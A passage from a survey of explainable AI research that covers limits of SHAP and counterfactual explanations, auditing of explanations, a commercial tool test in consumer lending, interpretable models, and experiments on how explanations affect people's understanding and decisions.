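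A limit on how fast the score can change would also help. Suppose the bank accepts scores of 0.5 or more, the counterfactual scores 0.6, and each £1,000 of income changes the score by at most 0.02. Then the bank would accept any income from £40,000 to £50,000 if everything else matched the counterfactual.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, though the proof for anchors requires rules that don't overlap. The results also hold when the bank is honest and has computed everything exactly.

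### Whether SHAP can answer a particular question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from a question a user wants answered, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, or whether a hospital's X-ray model reacts to a watermark. The paper covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

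Suppose the user picks one of two possible answers after seeing the attribution. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct choice among models for which one answer is true, and sensitivity the lowest among models for which the other is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

The attribution can't guarantee better results than ignoring it and tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 on both measures. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution number, there is a model that combines the two. This is possible because the attribution also depends on reference data far from the applicant, and changing the model there can produce any number while leaving its behaviour near the applicant the same.

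The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such cases. Neural networks usually meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem also requires some reference data outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always available.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that this worst-case result isn't confined to contrived models. For a family of simple one-variable polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from that of the model's slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing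 in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

SHAP was designed to divide up a score, not to predict what happens when an input changes, but people do use it to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

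Their alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, the test never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

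With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries are enough for a detection rate above 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000. A bank could easily run that many queries on its own model, but an applicant usually can't run any.

### How far the proofs apply to real models

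A real explanation may be a better guide than the theorems guarantee, because banks don't choose the least favourable function consistent with a letter. Training methods often favour fairly smooth models, and many developers limit the depth of their trees. But the applicant doesn't know this about the bank's model. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, a limit on the model's complexity makes an explanation informative only if the recipient knows about the limit.

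The positive results are also limited. An informative explanation rules something out, but possibly very little. The SHAP explanation in the two-flag example excluded some models but didn't answer the applicant's question. For trees of depth 20, the argument about using up the endpoints needs a sample of about a million people. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and they haven't yet measured how much information an explanation carries.

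Their framework covers only tabular data, so it does not apply to the reasons a language model gives for its answers. The SHAP proof also relies on continuous features, while many credit files consist largely of categories. Finally, these results concern explanations of single outputs, and explanations of a whole model can be easier to produce with guarantees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies how hard it is to compute the smallest explanation of certain formal kinds, such as a set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. For neural networks and groups of decision trees, it gives efficient methods that come provably close to the smallest explanation of the whole model on a fixed dataset, but proves that no comparable guarantee is possible for explanations of single outputs.

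### Checking explanations from the outside

Refused applicants could pool their letters, perhaps through a consumer organisation, and check whether the explanations match the bank's decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many letters this would take. The paper treats a local explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule meant to imitate the model within that region. An anchor fits this description directly, and gradients and LIME fit it if read as linear approximations. The auditor receives the decisions and explanations for a random set of people and has to estimate how often an explanation is seriously wrong within its own region.

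To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall inside its region, so the amount of data required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population that the smallest region covers. If that region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about a million cases. The lower bound is again a worst case, meaning that some model and explanations will defeat any auditor with too little data. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing procedure that always works with enough data, and the amount it needs depends on region size in nearly the same way.

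The region that an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

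Anchors, when applied to tables with few features, can have much larger regions, so outsiders can realistically audit its explanations. The analysis excludes SHAP, which doesn't define a region, and assumes that the auditor can't choose which cases to see. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing complex models requires a third party with more access, such as to the model or its training data. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model locally, and a provider could still mislead people in other ways.

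### When the bank and the applicant have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make the most direct case against legal duties to explain in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Their argument concerns local post-hoc explanations of decisions about people and has five premises.

1. **Many legally important explanations pass between opponents.** A developer who is debugging a model wants the most accurate explanation available. A bank that has refused someone wants an explanation that the person can't use against it.
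2. **Explanations serve the law's purposes only if they are true.** A false one won't help the applicant to contest the refusal or do better next time.
3. **A complex model has no single true reason for a decision.** LIME looks at the model near the applicant and SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population. Both are reasonable, and they can give different answers.
4. **The bank makes the choices that determine the explanation.** It chooses the method, the method's settings, the model and often the reference data.
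5. **An examiner can't show that the bank chose wrongly.** There is no correct explanation to compare with, and an examiner who can query the model would do better to test it directly.

They conclude that such explanations are either trivial or harmful when interests conflict, because an arbitrary choice can look like an objective reason.

The first premise is plausible for discrimination claims but less clearly true for advice on how to qualify. A bank profits from lending to people who repay, so it has some reason to tell a refused applicant what to improve. Bordt and colleagues don't measure how many real requests are hostile.

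A true explanation may also be less useful than the second premise suggests. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between changing one's circumstances to get a different decision and arguing that the original decision was wrong. For example, an applicant might contest a loan refusal because it relied on the default rate in their neighbourhood. The paper finds that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are of limited value for contesting decisions.

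Bordt and colleagues have good evidence that the bank can choose the explanation it prefers without falsifying anything. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. When they generated counterfactuals for one person from one model, fewer than half also worked for another model that had made the same decision. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even where they agreed. In a constructed example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one feature to another.

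Even without a single true reason, some explanations are easier to challenge than others. Anyone who can submit the changed application can check a counterfactual, so the bank can't safely invent one, though it can still choose a convenient one from a hundred true ones, perhaps one that doesn't mention postcode. A claim that income "contributed 0.375" is much harder to test unless the bank also discloses its method and reference data.

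The last premise is strongest for regulators, who can investigate discrimination by sending the model matched applications or comparing its decisions across groups, without relying on explanations that the bank selected. But refused applicants normally can't query the model, so an explanation isn't redundant for them. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful where people share a goal. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties' interests conflict.

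Cryptography can remove some of the bank's opportunities to cheat. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the bank first makes a cryptographic commitment that fixes its model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a proof that it ran an agreed version of LIME on that model. For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The bank could no longer use one model for decisions and a more acceptable one for explanations, or adjust LIME's settings for particular customers. It would still choose the original model, and a correctly computed explanation can still be uninformative.

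### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which address the proofs more directly. An explanation alone may be compatible with very different models, so the provider lists the conclusions that readers can safely draw and supports them with facts about how the model behaves near the input being explained.

Their main example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The card adds that:

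- The advice stays valid with any savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

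Without the card, a sensible applicant might open a checking account at the same time and unknowingly invalidate the advice.

The card's statements correspond to mathematical conditions. Let $t$ be the score needed for a loan and $x_C$ the counterfactual. The counterfactual is stable if there is a box around it, with a range for every feature, in which every possible applicant scores at least $t$. It is stable around the input if there is a box around the original applicant in which everybody gets a refusal but would be accepted after making the same change:

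$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr)$$

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability, and uninformative if it has neither. Knowing only that even higher savings would also be enough does not make it informative. The theorem requires a guarantee for only one region, so the bank's model as a whole can be arbitrarily complicated. That region might be too small to be useful, so the card reports its size.

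The same approach works less well for SHAP. In one of the models in a heart disease example, the predicted risk for a 43-year-old patient falls with age, even though the SHAP values for age rise among similar patients and would lead a doctor to expect the opposite. This can happen because the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, also change with age, which a chart of the age values alone doesn't show. The card therefore adds two lines that mark the smallest and largest changes in prediction when age varies for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the chart to predict the effect of age. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values become informative if the provider guarantees that they vary little enough within a region containing some share of patients.

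Cards partly answer the objection about opposed interests. The bank still chooses which counterfactual to put on the card, but a single refusal of someone inside the promised box would now prove the card wrong, provided the model hasn't changed. Making this promise requires good access to the model. A developer can read the box from a decision tree. A reseller that can only query a neural network could test thousands of points in the box and still miss an exception, unless it knew a limit on how fast the score can change.

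Günther and colleagues want cards to serve both Article 13 and Article 86 of the AI Act. Because instructions for use arrive with the product and each card describes one decision, the provider would in practice have to supply software that generates cards. Günther and colleagues suggest text templates that the software fills with computed values. A card could also support the explanation that the GDPR requires after a fully automated refusal. The AI Act does not require this format, and Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who receive a card misread explanations less often.

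## Computer tests of explanation tools and of interpretable models

Proofs show what an explanation method can guarantee in the worst case. Banks and regulators also need to know how a method performs on ordinary models, which researchers can test by computer, without asking anyone to read the explanations. Researchers have no answer key to compare an explanation with, but they can destroy what a model has learned and see whether the explanation changes, train a model whose reasons they already know, remove the features that an explanation names, or compare the results of several methods on the same output.

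### Sanity checks on saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests on methods that produce maps highlighting the important parts of an image. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The network can then no longer classify anything, so a map that reflected what it had learned should change completely. In the other test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

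Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers to mark whole regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Guided Backpropagation would produce a crisp outline of a bird even if the network had learned nothing, but a user who saw the outline might conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape.

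The bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients result after randomisation, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the originals. A developer who looked only at brightness would have missed this difference.

These tests can rule out a method but can't show that it is correct, because a program that converted the weights into random dots would also pass.

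Two retests from 2021 partly disagree about which methods fail. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to randomisation, which fits the 2018 results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the outcome depends on the images. In its experiment, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the researchers knew which object a correct map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object, so this test gives no reason to prefer either. Planting a known cause gives a clearer answer than randomisation does, but the planted causes are simple, and a method that finds them may still fail on a photograph where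 nobody knows the cause.

### Removing the features an explanation names

Another common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction drops. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this drop comprehensiveness, and a larger drop indicates a better explanation. The paper also describes sufficiency, which is the drop when only the top features are kept, so a smaller drop is better.

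The two can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a loan model adds 0.8 to an applicant's risk for a recent default, high debts or both, and 0.1 for a low income. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. One explanation names the default and another names the low income:

| Explanation | Score without the named feature | Score with only the named feature |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.9 | 0.8 |
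| Low income | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The low income ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because removing the default changes nothing while the debts remain. The default ranks higher on sufficiency, because it alone nearly reproduces the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats such reversals as a practical problem for developers and auditors, since a provider could report either measure and call it faithfulness.

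The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice, for example between adding noise to part of an image and filling it in with plausible content. A reason, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), is that a model that has never seen inputs with missing parts may respond to them oddly, so the measured drop can reflect how unusual the altered input is as well as how important the missing part was. The paper's solution is to train the model on masked inputs from the start, which doesn't help with testing an existing model. Researchers still use removal tests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for instance, uses a measure much like the Faithfulness metric in IBM's toolkit.

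An explanation method can identify the important features but be wrong about their direction, meaning whether each one pushes the output up or down. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features that researchers had extracted from a language model's internal activity. The researchers then altered each feature directly and measured the effect. SHAP's importance ranking had a modest correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects. Its correlation for direction was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. An explanation that correctly named income as important, but not whether it helped or harmed the application, would be of little use to an applicant.

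### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when developers run several explanation methods on one prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described two explanations of the same loan denial. Bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

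Almost all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME reports the weights of a simple model and SHAP reports shares of a score. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

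$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If LIME lists default, debts and income while SHAP lists debts, default and age, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, which also requires a shared feature to be in the same position, is zero.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, from logistic regression to neural networks for images. The methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

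Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since in theory they measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model either, because providers can influence explanations, including how much different methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) demonstrates. A bank therefore needs a way to tell which tool to trust.

### FinRegLab's test of commercial tools

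The most detailed attempt to provide one is a study of consumer lending by FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research centre, and two Stanford professors, who published first results in 2022 and an update in 2023. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) alongside open-source versions of LIME, SHAP and other methods. The report does not identify which company got which result. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard charity, so lenders had an interest in the outcome.

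The data came from one of the three major American credit bureaus and covered about 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers built four models to predict default within two years. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

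| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees added together) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

Four of the companies also supplied models of their own, which scored between 0.844 and 0.871.

#### Reasons for refusal

US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, usually no more than four. Five companies therefore each had to name four features behind each of 3,000 refusals. An applicant counted as refused if the predicted default risk was above 10%. The researchers also included four open-source tools.

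Since nobody knew the true reasons, Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with almost the same values on the four named features. If the model accepted that person, something else must have mattered. In the second, they improved the four features, left everything else unchanged, and measured how often the model reversed the refusal. They also ran both tests with random features for comparison.

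| Tools | Complex models: similar applicant accepted | Complex models: refusal reversed | Logistic regression: similar applicant accepted | Logistic regression: refusal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools clearly identified relevant features, while LIME did only slightly better than chance. Improving the features LIME named even raised the predicted risk slightly on average. LIME did much better on logistic regression, where improving the features it named reversed more refusals than improving those SHAP named, probably because LIME fits a linear model and logistic regression is close to linear.

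The remaining two tools also used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their values and ignored the sign, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favour. Complex models accepted 15% to 24% of the similar applicants that these tools identified. Whether a tool's ranking took the sign into account mattered more than whether the tool was commercial or open-source, since the open-source tools did about as well as the companies' own.

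The similar-applicant test favours the tools, because two people who match on a named feature usually resemble each other in related ways too. A tool could therefore name a feature that the model ignores and still pass, if that feature correlates with one the model uses. The test that changes only the named features avoids this problem. On the complex models, changing the features named by the four successful SHAP tools reduced the risk by more than changing a set of closely correlated features did, so correlation alone doesn't explain their success. But the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals. Four features out of 652 rarely decide a case, and some of the 3,000 applicants were far from approval.

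#### Agreement between tools

The results of the tools that did well also overlapped more, though the overlap was still limited. On complex models, two of the successful SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 features out of four for the same applicant, compared with 0.3 for two LIME tools.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement disappears once related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, count as one reason. Their figures only partly support this. Grouping the features into 14 types of information raised the SHAP tools' agreement only from 1.8 to 2.3. Using just four categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories even the LIME tools agreed on 2.4. When two SHAP tools named different features, those features tended to be correlated, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

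Applying the same SHAP tool to different models produced even less overlap. Only 30% of the features it identified for XGBoost and the larger neural network were the same. An applicant refused by two lenders with similarly accurate models could therefore receive mostly different reasons, and both sets might be right, because the models may use different patterns.

#### Advice on how to qualify

The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year, as a useful counterfactual explanation should. They knew which features could change in that time and by how much they typically changed. Some adjusted the most important features by trial and error, some used automated searches, and one looked for groups of accepted applicants whose position seemed attainable.

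| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants then accepted | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool found changes that would get 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant, too many for a bank to list in a letter. The tools also rarely agreed on which features to change. For XGBoost, a typical pair of tools had no suggested feature in common for 88% of applicants.

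Some of this difficulty comes from the test, which counted each feature separately even though real changes in behaviour affect many at once. Paying off a credit card, for example, might alter dozens of the 652. The result still suggests that a short counterfactual, of the kind the EU's Court of Justice mentioned in the Dun & Bradstreet case, may be hard to find for a model with hundreds of inputs. The companies' four reasons for refusal often didn't help either, since for about a third of applicants they had no feature in common with the same company's suggested path to acceptance.

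#### Causes of unequal outcomes

Lenders also need to know whether a model disadvantages particular groups, and why. Blattner and colleagues inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Their main measure was the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants divided by the rate for white applicants, so 1 means equal rates. Each tool had to identify the ten features most responsible for the gap in approval rates.

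To check the answers, the researchers resampled the applicants so that a feature named by a tool had the same distribution in both groups. For XGBoost, equalising the top three features in this way raised the approval ratio by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random features. The successful tools combined a feature's correlation with race and its importance to the model. It made little difference whether they measured importance with SHAP, LIME or another method, although LIME had done badly at explaining individual refusals by the same model. Three tools ignored importance, and they beat random features only 19% of the time when the researchers equalised one feature at a time. Two of the three used versions of a technique long popular with lenders, which leaves out or adjusts one feature at a time and recalculates the gap between the groups.

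The results were less favourable when the researchers changed the ten named features directly. For XGBoost, 68% of the responses narrowed the difference between the groups' average predicted risks, but only 4% improved the approval ratio. Whether a tool had found the causes of the disparity therefore depended on how the researchers measured it.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a shorter, earlier paper from the same project, reported that dropping the features named as causes generally failed to make models fairer and often made them much less accurate. Automated searches for fairer models worked better and didn't need to identify the causes first. With the cut-off at 20% predicted risk, the fairest alternatives to XGBoost raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants by 10 to 20 percentage points, from about 56%. They also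 approved more people who later defaulted.

#### What lenders can take from the study

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that some tools give reliable information about complex models but that none is best for every task. The study's results support this with some qualifications. They show which tools beat chance, but not whether any tool found the most important features. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so they couldn't test the final step, turning technical features into reasons a customer can understand. FinRegLab adds that current tools can't directly identify interactions inside complex models. For example, if late mortgage payments matter much more when the mortgage is large, a list that names the two features separately leaves out the actual reason.

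For a bank buying software, the tests may be more useful than the ranking of tools. They require only applicant data and a model the bank can query, so the bank can repeat them on its own model before relying on a vendor's explanations.

### Using an interpretable model instead

A bank could avoid many of these tests by choosing a model that needs no separate explanation, and Rudin's 2018 paper argues that it should do so for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. Rudin also thinks that interpretable models can usually be about as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful by themselves, such as income or past defaults. If so, a bank that uses a black box risks a wrong explanation for little gain in accuracy.

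The point about faithfulness is correct, but it doesn't follow that imperfect explanations are useless. In the lending study, the better SHAP tools did pick out relevant features. The claim about accuracy therefore matters more, and benchmarks can test it.

Much of the recent evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a modern generalized additive model, with one curve per feature. A reader can reproduce the exact calculation behind an applicant's score by reading the applicant's value off each curve and adding the values up.

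*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC at 0.919, while two leading black boxes, LightGBM and XGBoost, both scored 0.917. The EBM's lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the reported averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001, a difference that hardly matters for most purposes.

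A large medical comparison found the same. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an EBM on survey answers from 88,413 people. The EBM scored 0.843, and the best alternative, a large pretrained model for tables called TabICL, scored 0.844. The EBM processed everyone in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes. The paper attributes high reported accuracy in this field to leakage, where the inputs partly reveal the answer, rather than to the type of model.

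Other results are less favourable to Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network for tables beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset. The network equalled XGBoost on two datasets but was slightly behind on three others. In the lending study, logistic regression scored 0.05 below XGBoost, a gap that would mean many more wrong decisions at a large bank. The complex models also generally had smaller racial disparities. But the lending study wasn't a fair test of Rudin's claim, because the logistic regression had 44 features and XGBoost had 652. The researchers also didn't include an EBM among their own models or set out to assess interpretable ones.

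The answer also depends on how simple a model has to be. An EBM with 652 features would have hundreds of curves, too many for anyone to keep in mind. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* includes two more compact models, whose average AUC was between 0.006 and 0.014 below that of the leading three. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, found that methods that explicitly search for a small model also take much longer to train. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. This paper compares interpretable methods with one another, so a bank could use it to choose among them but not to work out what it would lose by giving up a black box.

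For decisions based on tabular data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin if an EBM counts as interpretable, but the support is weaker if the model has to fit on a page. A bank can easily check this on its own data by training both an EBM and a black box. If they are equally accurate, the bank has little reason to use the black box, because the EBM's explanation of each score is exact and the bank doesn't have to test a separate explanation tool.

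### Images and language

Rudin's argument is much weaker for images and text, because their raw inputs mean little by themselves. A curve showing how an eye disease diagnosis depends on one pixel's brightness would explain nothing. The model has to combine pixels into shapes, or words into meanings, and neural networks do this well largely because they learn combinations that nobody specified.

Researchers are trying to build interpretable models for these tasks too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier whose design shows how much each patch of the picture contributed. Its maps changed a great deal under the 2018 randomisation test, as they should. Even if the contributions are exact, they show a doctor where the evidence was but not what the model found there. A bright patch over a blood vessel could mean that the model responded to bleeding, the vessel's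 width or a flaw in the photograph.

For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes training a model so that its attributions predict what happens when part of the input is masked. This makes the explanation a goal of training instead of something a separate tool recovers afterwards. A user could check an attribution by removing the words it marks as important, and the model would already have been trained on text with gaps.

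## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation that passes every automated test can still be useless to the person reading it. Suppose the bank's lending manager gets a SHAP chart with each score. The manager might feel that they understand the model, correctly predict the next applicant's score, notice when a score is wrong, or make better lending decisions. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

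### Feeling that one understands

People's own opinion is the easiest outcome to measure, and it can be favourable even when an explanation contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) took the idea of empty explanations from an older psychology experiment about jumping the queue at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

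Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with an IT background a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. The participants had to plan a diet for their mother, who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, and another got real ones that described what the app calculated and how certain it was. The third got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

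| Number out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With groups this small, the differences between empty and real explanations mean very little, and even the gap between zero and four salads could be chance. But the increase in how well people felt they understood is hard to dismiss. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the content had any effect.

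Extra detail can also win support for a bad model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which people supported a discriminatory model more when its explanations were padded with detailed but distracting material, such as accuracy statistics.

Good explanations can lower people's trust in a model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed non-experts explanations of biased models from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and two other tools. The better people understood a model, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted it. When the researchers redesigned the displays to be clearer, comprehension rose and trust fell. A bank that picked whichever explanation made people trust its model most could therefore reject the most informative one.

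### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output are also better at noticing its errors. They ran four experiments with 3,800 paid online participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-feature formula was simple enough to memorise, since each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000.

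In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who could see the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. Going by the published test statistics, their errors were about 0.9 standard deviations smaller, which is a large effect. This supports using simple, visible models, at least when the goal is to anticipate what they will do.

Seeing how a simple model worked did not lead people to make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, although everyone would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. People with the simple model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

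To test whether people noticed the model's errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it put so much weight on bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment, where 750 new participants saw prices closer to the American average. In both experiments, people without a model priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms better than people with a model.

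The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 participants, but not among those who also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The harm probably occurred because people who were busy reading a formula paid less attention to the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw no formula.

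Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their judgement before showing the model's, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. A bank could do all of this with an interpretable model. But the participants were lay people, and all the experiments used one kind of model. A lending manager who had worked with a formula for months might no longer find it distracting.

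### Clinicians with biased advice

Experts might do better, since they can compare an explanation with what they know. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw two written cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also got image-based explanations of the predictions.

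| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

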